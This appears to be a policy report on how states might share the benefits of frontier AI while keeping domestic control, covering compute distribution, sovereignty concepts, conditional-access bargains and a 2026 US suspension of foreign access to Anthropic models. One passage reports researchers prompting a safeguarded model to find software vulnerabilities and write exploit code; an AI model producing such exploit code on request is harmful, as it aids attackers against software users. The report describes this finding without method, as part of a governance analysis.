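# Where states can coordinate on sharing the benefits of advanced AI while keeping domestic control

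## What is to be shared, and what states want to keep

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. People, firms and governments nearly everywhere else can use these systems, usually by paying for them, but have little say in what the systems can do, what they cost or who may use them. This has led to two demands. One is for benefit-sharing, which means deliberate efforts to widen or speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits beyond what markets do unaided. The other is for AI sovereignty, which means that governments keep control over how their own hospitals, schools, courts and armies use AI. These demands conflict because a state that obtains advanced AI from abroad usually gives its supplier, and the supplier's government, some power over it.

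Diplomats and researchers have proposed several ways for states to share the benefits of advanced AI while keeping domestic control, including guarantees of access, safety rules that other states recognise, pooled computing power, jointly built models and international funds. All respond to a dilemma that the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a memo by seven Canadian and European research institutions, presents in stark terms: a state without frontier developers can adopt foreign systems and risk dependency and coercion, or hold back and risk economic and military weakness. The memo recommends that such states build frontier models together, and its case is stronger if both alternatives look bad.

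Still, states and their citizens do lose access. The United States suspended foreign access to frontier models in June 2026, and AI companies had restricted access by country well before that. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) records where the main chatbots were available in January 2025. Google's Gemini was available in Venezuela, but OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude were not. None of the three was available in Iran, Russia or Syria.

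### Who holds the computing power

Compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is the part of this imbalance that researchers can best measure. The Paris Peace Forum memo puts the United States' share of global AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. The American and Chinese figures match a May 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI based its estimate on a list of large AI chip clusters that covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the split is approximate.

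Newer figures come from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory mounts the finished silicon for use. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports from these records that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing within this series, and was 78 per cent for the first half of 2026 alone, as 何 reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data. The 72 per cent figure counts deliveries over several years, while the earlier 75 per cent figure counted working clusters on one date, so the difference between them does not show a decline.

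China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but a much lower share of computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. Smuggling makes these shares less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power in the country.

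National shares also don't show which companies own the compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government that wants assured computing power will therefore often be negotiating with an American company whose products fall under American export rules.

Only 32 countries have AI-specific data centres, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026). That leaves around 160 relying on infrastructure abroad. The leading countries also depend on others. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

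Having a data centre on its own soil does not by itself give a state control over it. A state can tax and inspect a foreign-owned plant but may have no say over what the owner ships there next year. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps 137 positions that a country can occupy in the supply chain, and separates where firms have their headquarters from where production happens. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine positions, while operations on Swiss territory account for one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through operations on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link gives a government control by itself.

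### What there is to share, and why anyone would

In their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Dennis and colleagues use a classification that usefully separates what is shared from what the giver or receiver hopes to gain, a distinction missing from speeches about "sharing AI".

The benefits of AI can be shared as development resources, access to finished systems, or financial proceeds. Development resources are compute, data, trained people, and knowledge of how to train a model. A group of states might run a common computing centre, much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN, or a rich government might pay for developers in a poor country to rent time on a commercial cloud. People can get access to finished systems through an ordinary application, through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's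 software send requests to a model on the supplier's machines, or through an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. Suppliers can also widen access by charging less in poorer countries. Financial proceeds are the money AI earns, which companies or governments could pass on as cash, as shares in AI companies, or through a global development fund.

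Resources, access and money are far from interchangeable for a state that cares about control. In their summary, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis point out that sharing resources does the most to help a country build its own AI. It also raises the most serious security concerns, because the same chips and know-how can be used for military and criminal ends, and spreading them thinly could slow progress at the frontier. Access to AI systems is easier to arrange, though someone has to guard against misuse. Money gives the recipient the most freedom to choose what to buy, but companies and treasuries are reluctant to give it up, and a country can receive yearly payments without gaining any influence over how AI develops.

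Clare and colleagues note as a difficulty that international efforts to share the benefits of AI may be redundant if the market is already spreading access. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models through an API has been falling quickly. But low prices do not help people who are offline. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an International Telecommunication Union figure that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet. Spreading the use of AI through the market also does not in itself spread control over it. The objection does have force against schemes that would only subsidise what people can already buy.

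As for motives, Dennis and colleagues find three.

**Growth.** Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise productivity or improve health care and schooling in their countries. Without intervention, the gains may go mainly to rich countries and owners of capital. Automation could even take away the advantage in labour-intensive work that many poorer economies depend on.

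**Technological self-determination** here means a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its people's values, needs and interests, "without undue external influence or control". The worry is about power more than income. States that control AI could extract concessions from those that need it, as states that control oil or payment systems already do.

**Geopolitical aims.** A frontier state (one that hosts developers of frontier models) can offer AI in exchange for something it wants. It might ask for adherence to safety standards, help enforcing export controls, or diplomatic support against a rival. It may also simply want customers for its companies. China's Global AI Governance Initiative names shared benefits as a principle, and in 2024 the United States pledged $100 million through a partnership to expand AI access and skills in developing countries.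 Both governments were also pursuing their own interests, and Dennis and colleagues do not assume otherwise.

One agreement can serve some of these motives at the expense of another. In the partnership on AI between the United Arab Emirates and the United States, as Song and colleagues describe it, the Emirates get secure access to American frontier compute and in return accept export controls and limits on collaboration with China. The deal serves the Emirates' growth by giving them computing power that few countries can buy. The United States gains geopolitically by drawing a wealthy partner towards its own suppliers and away from Chinese ones. But the Emirates lose some self-determination, because they are less free to choose whom they work with. Better drafting would not remove this conflict, since the restriction is what the United States wanted from the deal. Clare and colleagues argue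 more generally that dependence is a danger to a recipient that seeks self-determination, while a frontier state with geopolitical aims may regard it as "a positive feature".

A broken promise can also leave a state worse off than no promise at all. A government might shelve its own computing centre because a frontier state has offered guaranteed access, and then lose that access when the frontier state changes its mind. Dennis and colleagues raise this danger and conclude that sharing schemes will probably need mechanisms to make the giver keep its promise.

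The Emirates agreed to the terms, which can be seen as a use of sovereignty rather than a loss of it, since a state that could never bind itself could not sign any treaty. Which it was depends largely on what counts as "undue" in the definition of self-determination, and on what a state needs before its consent means much. Accounts of AI sovereignty disagree about this.

### What sovereignty over AI could mean

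The oldest idea is self-sufficiency, which holds that because a sovereign state controls its territory, it should also produce at home whatever its AI depends on. Recent writers mostly bring up this idea to reject it, but the fear behind it is reasonable. A state that relies on foreign chips and models has to worry that a foreign government will cut off the supply, and an army that analyses its data on a foreign company's cloud has to wonder who else can read it. Governments have learned from export controls that such worries are practical.

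In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) concluded that almost no country can feasibly control the full "AI stack", because a few firms and places dominate crucial steps. The stack consists of minerals, energy, chips, networks, digital infrastructure, data, models and applications, together with the talent and governance that every layer needs. Even the United States, China and the European Union, which they rank as the broadest leaders, lack a fully integrated stack. They instead recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government would list its dependencies at each layer, decide which ones it can realistically reduce, buy from several suppliers, and insist on technical standards that let it move its data and software elsewhere.

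Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC all donate to Brookings. The report discloses this and denies that donors influenced its findings. Its conclusion that most countries should keep buying from abroad suits those donors, but it is hard to dispute on the facts because so few places can make advanced chips. Writers with quite different sympathies have reached the same conclusion.

Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, calls sovereignty "agency under constraint" in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026). He asks whether a state can still make choices that matter, even if it doesn't control every layer of the technology. It should be able to switch providers, impose conditions on them, adapt the technology, and take part freely in making national and international rules. A "sovereign cloud" in a local building that runs on a foreign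 provider's technology may fail this test entirely, and so may a "national" model built on one that a foreign company controls. Belli calls such projects sovereignty-washing. Song and colleagues also observe that technology firms sell "sovereignty as a service" and deepen the dependence they claim to remove.

Belli acknowledges that his tests have a weakness, because the right to switch suppliers is worth little without an alternative. Common technical standards can make it easier to leave a supplier, but nearly all the alternatives at the frontier come from two countries. A state that has fallen out with both will have no good supplier to move to, even if its software is portable.

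The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, offers a cooperative version of sovereignty to fill that gap. In *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, Belli and Bhinder define it as a country's ability to understand, build and regulate digital technology, including AI, and to benefit from it in ways that suit its own priorities. The means include open-source software, interoperability and cooperation with trusted partners. Since Belli is an author of both works, the second should not count as independent support for the first, but it does add the argument that working with other states can increase a state's autonomy. Partners can jointly afford what none could afford alone, and a state with several partners is harder to coerce than a state with one. Where partners do not trust each other, open-source software and compatible systems keep it possible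 to leave. Belli says in his own essay that finding areas for cooperation is less difficult than building institutions that last when their members are unequal and the great powers are competing.

These authors agree more than the number of definitions suggests. None of them thinks that sovereignty requires a country to make everything itself, and all of them want governments to keep alternatives open. They differ over what a country should do when it cannot have both the best AI and control of it. Song and colleagues regard failure to use frontier systems as one of the greatest threats to sovereignty, because a state that falls behind will come to depend on those that did not. They would keep some computing power at home for health care, national security and core public administration, and get the rest wherever it is best. Belli considers frontier systems less important, and thinks that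 countries can gain real influence from specialised models, public-sector applications and a voice in technical standards. Which of them is right probably depends on how much better the best systems are than those a country can run for itself, and the answer could be different for a tax office and an air force.

From here on, AI sovereignty means a state's practical ability to choose, regulate, adapt and replace the AI systems used on its territory. It does not require owning every part of them. A health ministry that uses a foreign model to help read X-rays has this ability if it chose the model from real alternatives, can forbid uses it considers unsafe, can adapt the model to local patients and languages, and could replace it before clinics suffered if the supplier withdrew. Most ministries will be able to do some of these things and not others, so sovereignty is a matter of degree, and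 a state can give up a little of one ability to gain more of another.

### Whom "Global Majority" covers

Much of the argument over benefit-sharing concerns countries with no frontier developers and little bargaining power, and writers disagree about what to call them. Okolo and Raji use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities others have racialised as ethnic minorities. Dennis and colleagues use "low- and middle-income countries", which the World Bank defines as those with a national income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023.

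The two labels cover different countries, and China is hard to classify under either. It lies in Asia and fell under the World Bank's income line, but it hosts frontier developers and exports AI infrastructure. Okolo and Raji treat it as a notable exception. The Emirates are also in Asia but are far too rich to meet the income test. Belli and Bhinder avoid the problem by referring to "technologically dependent" countries, which range from emerging economies to highly developed ones. Their term is useful because a rich European state may rely on American models as heavily as a poor African one does. But it obscures an important difference, since the European state has far more money and diplomatic weight to address its dependence.

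Here the Global Majority means the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania outside the rich industrial states, with China treated separately as a frontier state. The group is varied, and India's prospects have little in common with those of a small island economy. According to Okolo and Raji, its members share a reliance on AI that was mostly designed by others for other circumstances. Developers train these systems largely on Western data, and the systems often perform worse where conditions and customs differ. Access alone is therefore of limited benefit to these countries, because even a cheap model may be of little use to a hospital if it handles the local language badly and nobody in the country can correct it.

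### Coordination points

States that disagree about how to use AI may still be able to agree on a coordination point, meaning a specific rule, service or institution, while each keeps its other decisions about AI at home. Similarly, two countries can honour each other's driving licences while each sets its own speed limits. In AI, a group of states might agree that a supplier must give a year's notice before withdrawing a model from public services, without agreeing on whether the police should be allowed to use that model.

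Whether a particular arrangement deserves the name is a matter of its terms, and four questions bring these out.

1. **What does a state commit?** It may be money, electricity, data or a promise to apply certain safety rules. In the Emirati case the price included limits on working with a third country, which is easy to overlook in an agreement about chips.
2. **What does it still decide alone?** A state might keep full authority over how its schools use AI and have none over which model they get. The answer has to name actual decisions, since almost every agreement affirms sovereignty in general terms.
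3. **What happens if a state leaves, or others cut it off?** Downloaded models keep running after a quarrel, whereas a model behind an API can stop the same afternoon. The state's position on that day shows how much it could afford to refuse on all the days before.
4. **Who sets the terms?** Countries can be free to join or stay out and still have had no part in the drafting. Okolo and Raji observe that the EU's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, have gained ground internationally without the inclusion of most Global Majority countries, which then come under pressure to conform to them.

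## Why a state would accept or refuse a bargain

Most proposals for sharing AI between states are for conditional access, in which a frontier state offers models, chips or money, and other states agree in return to follow safety rules or stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that many international agreements look like deals of this kind. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for instance, poorer countries provide genetic resources and receive a share of the resulting benefits.

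Safety rules need such an inducement because every state is safer when the others follow them, but each may gain by ignoring them. A state with a young AI industry may also fear that the rules will keep it small. A benefit that only members receive gives such a state a reason to join. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names participation as a main difficulty for any international body that sets AI safety standards and suggests, as one of its more speculative ideas, that access to frontier AI could be the incentive. Proposals still combine safety rules with access to AI resources. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) pairs cross-border reporting on high-risk models with coordinated management of chips and computing power, partly to make access to them fairer.

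### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, worked out the exchange in some detail. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, addressed the plan to the United States and its democratic allies, but would open membership to most states that accept its terms. Members would make three commitments:

- to hold frontier AI within their borders to common safety standards;
- to share its benefits, with the states that gain most obliged to contribute most;
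- to coordinate export controls and other measures so that non-members cannot build or obtain high-risk systems.

The benefits compensate members for the burden of the rules and controls, and the controls stop outsiders from undercutting members that follow the rules.

A state without frontier developers would give up the option of hosting unregulated frontier AI and would help enforce export controls. In return, it could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for its people, and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to say which benefits would make the deal attractive. The frontier states would pay for these benefits and regulate their own companies. They would gain partners in enforcing their export controls and some assurance that a catastrophe would not begin in a country with lax rules.

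Members would keep a good deal of domestic control. The common standards would cover only catastrophic risks, and models without dangerous capabilities would fall outside the scheme, so each state could decide how its schools or courts used them. An intergovernmental organisation would write the standards and each member would put them into its own law, subject to inspections and reviews by other members. But a state that failed to comply would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. Its freedom to use ordinary AI would be worth less if it could lose access to the models and chips over a dispute about dangerous AI.

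That threat depends on the chip supply chain, where the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value. O'Keefe concedes that the plan would be much weaker if China stayed out and built its own chip industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that controls have already led firms to reduce their need for the most advanced chips through methods such as better memory management and synthetic data.

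### Sharing to protect a lead

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen (2024) gives two reasons why sharing would serve American interests. It could help recruit members for a safety coalition like O'Keefe's, and it could secure the American lead, so that frontier developers can slow down and test their systems without a rival overtaking them.

The United States would offer different things to different partners. An ally might get monitored access to advanced models that are not on public sale, in return for acting at home against the spread of AI weapons. A state that supplies essential parts, such as Taiwan, might get money and military protection in exchange for secure deliveries and tighter export controls. Even a rival might receive narrow AI tools useful mainly for defence if it credibly agreed to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American models. Justen also suggests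 sharing models one to three generations behind the best, or providing them only through an API, which the supplier can switch off.

These offers would leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, and Justen doubts they would be enough for a state that had to give up something as large as its own advanced AI programme. Such a state might want what he calls power-sharing, which could include receiving the trained parameters of the best models or a veto over how the United States develops and uses them. Without this, he argues, China could fear that it would stop its own work and get nothing in return if the United States broke the agreement.

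Much of the plan also assumes that the US government has frontier AI to share. Justen acknowledges that the benefits may go mainly to companies, which would leave the government with little to share except tax revenue. The government can more easily withhold AI than share it, because it can ban exports of technology it does not own.

### When joining pays

A simple calculation brings out what a state has to weigh. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real country. Let *B* be the benefit of access, *p* the chance that the supplier cuts it off, *L* the loss if that happens after the state has come to rely on it, and *C* the cost of complying with the conditions. *A* is the outside option, meaning what the state can obtain if it refuses the agreement or is expelled from it. The state joins if

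(1 − p)B − pL − C > A

which is the same as

p < (B − C − A) / (B + L).

| Case | B | L | C | A | The state joins if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 13% |
| Half the loss from a cut-off | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Better outside option | 10 | 20 | 1 | 7 | 7% |
| Twice the benefit and twice the loss | 20 | 40 | 1 | 5 | 23% |

With the starting values, a deal whose benefit is twice the outside option stops being worthwhile once the chance of a cut-off reaches about one in eight. A state can reduce *L* by keeping a backup system. Halving *L* would raise this limit to 20 per cent if the backup were free, but only to 15 per cent if it added 1 to *C*. Doubling the benefit alone would raise the limit to 35 per cent. But a state will usually rely more heavily on a more useful system, and if *L* doubles as well, the limit is only 23 per cent.

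The alternatives to accepting a bargain have been improving. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan 2026) reports that China's top diplomat called for a global AI cooperation organisation in June 2026, while the G7 was discussing access to American models for "trusted partners". States can also download open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best of these were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A frontier state that wants commitments in return for access therefore has to offer more than it once did, or make its promises more believable.

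The formula treats *p* as a fixed chance, but the supplier chooses whether to cut a state off. The threat is also more useful to a supplier when the state has more to lose, so *p* may rise with *L*. The formula omits timing and the choices of other states. A cut-off after ten good years is very different from one after ten weeks, and refusing is harder if every neighbour has joined and enforces the export controls. The formula also leaves out the safety that the agreement produces, because a state enjoys much of that whether it joins or not.

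It also reduces the conditions to a single cost, though a government may care as much about who wrote them. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations count of participation in seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the members of the G7, with 9 per cent of the world's population, took part in all seven, but one of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, which no other country could have joined. That restriction does not explain why 118 countries took part in none.

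### Whether sharing is needed, affordable or politically possible

Dennis and colleagues raise five objections to benefit-sharing in general: it may be redundant, intractable, risky, constrained by geopolitics, or coercive. They don't consider any of these fatal, but they think some schemes will not justify their costs.

Falling prices and free models are the main evidence that sharing is redundant. Price was still an obstacle when Dennis and colleagues wrote. They calculated that sending a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost about $18. Doing this once a month would have taken roughly 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. The argument from price gets weaker as prices fall. A better argument for sharing is that cheap access today does not guarantee access next year, so a government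 that wants a guarantee would need more than an ordinary subscription.

Sharing may be intractable because the states and companies that would have to pay for it have little reason to. Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. No international court can force a government to deliver the computing power it promised. The parts of a scheme also depend on each other, because a country can do little with training data if it lacks chips, engineers and reliable electricity. The exchange proposed by O'Keefe and Justen partly addresses these problems, because a frontier state that gets safety commitments or help with export controls has a reason to keep sharing. It does less for countries with little to offer in return. For them, Dennis and colleagues recommend beginning with internet infrastructure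 and narrow applications in health or farming, which are easier to agree on and carry fewer risks.

Geopolitics could limit sharing most when AI is most important, because a government that regards AI as decisive for its security will not want to give it away. But competition between the United States and China also prompts offers to share. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Xi Jinping had told the Politburo to help countries of the Global South strengthen their technological capabilities, and complained that Washington was focusing on export controls instead. This rivalry gives bargaining power to a country that both want as a partner. The country may lose that bargaining power once it signs if, as in the Emirati agreement, it has to distance itself from one to get help from the other.

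### Whether sharing feeds a race

Sharing could make AI more dangerous by putting capable systems within reach of more people who would misuse them. The risk depends largely on what is shared and how. A tool that identifies crop diseases from photographs is of little use to a weapons programme. Suppliers that provide access through an API can limit what users do, and cloud companies can check whether a customer is training a high-risk model. Dennis and colleagues add that misuse could do the most harm in poorer countries, which are less able to respond, so recipients have their own reasons to want safeguards.

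A harder worry to answer is that sharing draws more states into competition at the frontier, where each may cut corners to get ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to deploy a powerful new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3. In each round it can wait or deploy, and at the end of every round it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state that deploys can use the most capable version it knows how to build, which is more likely to win the race, or a weaker version it understands better, which is less likely to cause a disaster. Only a state at level 3 can deploy without any danger.

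Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner of the race loses nothing and its rival loses *e*, a number between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call *e* enmity because it measures how much a state minds its rival's victory. Since *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

If enmity is moderate, or the lagging state's technology is poor, that state does not deploy while it is behind, because a small chance of winning is not worth the danger. Once it catches up, it begins to deploy, and the risk to both states rises. A gift of technology could therefore bring a state into a race it would have avoided. But if enmity is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it deploys even while behind. Catching up then makes it more careful, since it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the shared risk falls.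 Stafford and colleagues prove that, within certain ranges of the other values, which effect occurs depends on *e* multiplied by the chance that the lagging state's basic technology ends the race, through victory or disaster. When this product is above a threshold, an unequal race is more dangerous than an even one. Below the threshold, the even race is more dangerous, until the product is so small that neither state deploys early.

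States in this model learn only through their own research, so applying it to benefit-sharing means treating a gift of technology as a step up in knowledge. The model also assumes that research is free and moves at a fixed speed, and that the two states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour open to them. Stafford and colleagues found similar results with three states, but they warn against using the model as a general argument for widening or narrowing the gap between great powers. Reducing enmity is the safer policy because it never increases the risk of disaster in their model.

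Most countries that ask for a share of AI's benefits are not close to competing in this race, and subsidised chatbots would not change that. The model matters more for China, which is about seven months behind the United States according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). It may also matter more for a few middle powers that have real AI resources but cannot match either country on their own. A frontier state therefore has some reason to treat help with training advanced models differently from access to finished ones.

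Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that AI competition is a stag hunt rather than a race. In a stag hunt, an example from game theory, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for smaller prey alone. Each does best by cooperating, provided they can trust the other to do the same. If Babic and Wong are right about the United States and China, distrust is a bigger obstacle to a bargain than conflicting interests.

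### Coercion and broken promises

A frontier state can put pressure on others before it has shared anything. Dennis and colleagues describe how it might restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in exchange for concessions. The restriction lowers *A*, the other state's outside option in the illustration above. Suppose that new export controls reduce *A* from 5 to 2, and that the chance of a cut-off is 20 per cent. The deal is then worth 3 to the other state, so it signs, although it had 5 before the controls. We can infer from this only that the state preferred the deal to its remaining option, not that it gained overall.

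Pressure can also come later. A country may accept a generous offer, build its tax system and hospitals around a foreign model, and let its own technical teams shrink. *L* grows every year, until the supplier's government can get its way just by mentioning that access might end. Safety conditions can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. A recipient that accepts chips containing devices that let outsiders monitor their use gives up some control over its own computing. Two other conditions that Dennis and colleagues mention, a ban on developing competing models and a requirement to use only the supplier's cloud, would make it harder for the recipient to leave.

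Some American policy analysts state such aims openly. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". A clinic may benefit from the application, but its government would end up with less computing power of its own and a worse outside option. Another article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". These are analysts' proposals and don't prove what the government intends. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* criticizes actual policy, arguing that the Trump administration treats foreign investment mainly as tribute and shows little interest in reciprocity.

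The best reply to the charge of coercion is that refusing to sign does not end a country's dependence. A ministry that buys a foreign model on the open market still relies on the same supplier and the same government, but without any promise of continued access. An agreement can improve its position if it helps pay for a backup or includes a continuity clause, which limits when and how fast a supplier or its government may cut off access. Coercion also has a downside for the state that uses it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, on an American plan to ration chips by country, predicted that states facing restrictions would gradually move towards open models and their own mid-range systems. That prospect may restrain a supplier, but the move would be too slow to help a hospital that suddenly loses its software.

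So the recipient's decision depends largely on whether it can believe the promise. Justen lists several ways to make American commitments more credible, including treaties, outside inspectors and a record of keeping smaller promises. The two sides could also proceed in small steps that either can reverse, or deposit something valuable with a neutral party and forfeit it if they break their promise. He calls the deposit speculative. He also fears that none of these tools would bind a state whose AI had made it powerful enough to break any agreement with few consequences.

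Terms that reassure the supplier may alarm the recipient, and vice versa. O'Keefe worries that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips and models, and so wants benefits designed to prevent this. The obvious way is to provide services that the supplier can withdraw, but the easier they are to withdraw, the more the recipient has to trust the supplier. If a model runs on the recipient's own machines, the recipient relies less on the supplier, but the supplier cannot take the model back if the recipient breaks the safety rules.

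A bargain is more secure if each side would lose by breaking it. In *The IAEA Solution*, another draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a pact in which a lagging state gives up its own research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays constant, so the laggard could always rejoin the race if the leader stopped sharing. In some cases in the model, sharing technology works but payments alone do not. If the leader only pays the laggard to stay out, the gap widens until the leader has no more reason to pay, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse from the start. In other cases, only payments work.

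When the final prize is large and ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable, this kind of pact needs the right gap between the leader and the laggard. In one example, it held when the laggard was two discoveries behind. The laggard preferred to race when it was one behind, and the leader preferred to keep its discoveries to itself when the laggard was three or more behind. A leader may still share with a state that is far behind if it fears that state's own research could cause accidents. But most Global Majority countries cannot threaten to join the race, and their research is unlikely to raise that fear. They need something else the frontier state wants, such as a market, a mineral or a site for data centres, that they can withhold if it breaks its promise.

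Pax Silica is an American-led declaration on AI supply chains. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, fifteen countries have signed it since December 2025. Its members have resources to offer. Gulf states, for example, bring energy and capital, and Australia brings minerals. Even these partners have reason to doubt that the rules bind everyone equally, because the United States asked them to coordinate export controls while it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee. Pablo Chavez, a technology policy researcher quoted by the think tank CEPA, said this imposed discipline on the coalition while making exceptions for Washington.

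## Guaranteed access to frontier models

An access guarantee would commit a frontier state, or a company based there, to keep a model available to foreign users except in circumstances both sides have agreed on. The recipient would still decide what to use the model for. The United States first used export controls to take an AI model away from foreign users in June 2026, on a Friday evening and without notice. It reversed most of the decision within three weeks. The episode is the best evidence so far of what a guarantee would have to withstand.

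### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that search important software for weaknesses before attackers find them. Allied governments were joining the programme at the time. Canada had received access to Mythos earlier that month, according to Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (2026). On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to get access. CPO Magazine listed NATO and South Korea's internet security agency among other bodies that expected to join.

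Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the suspension to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) presents both Sacks's account and the company's.

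The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

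American organisations got access back first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 organisations that included many of the largest US companies, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). He named the organisations in an annex and extended the permission to their foreign employees (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). A Canadian engineer at an American company named in the annex could therefore use Mythos 5 while the Canadian government had no access.

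Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as writing that exports of either model no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after it went offline. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones.

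After the public model returned to everyone, the EU and Britain, two of Washington's closest partners, were still a version behind on the model that matters most for defending their networks. ENISA eventually obtained Mythos 5, but Techzine reported that it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an insider, Britain's AI Security Institute did not have it either, although it had been one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos. The European Commission and ENISA have responded by drafting a plan for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due at the end of 2026.

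The terms for restoring the models covered only Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell it quickly about serious misuse, set aside computing power and staff for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. This gave the government, which had ordered the suspension, something close to an access guarantee. Foreign customers regained service but received no new promise about future access. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement "a fragile truce".

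### The delay to GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The next day, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned the public release for 9 July.

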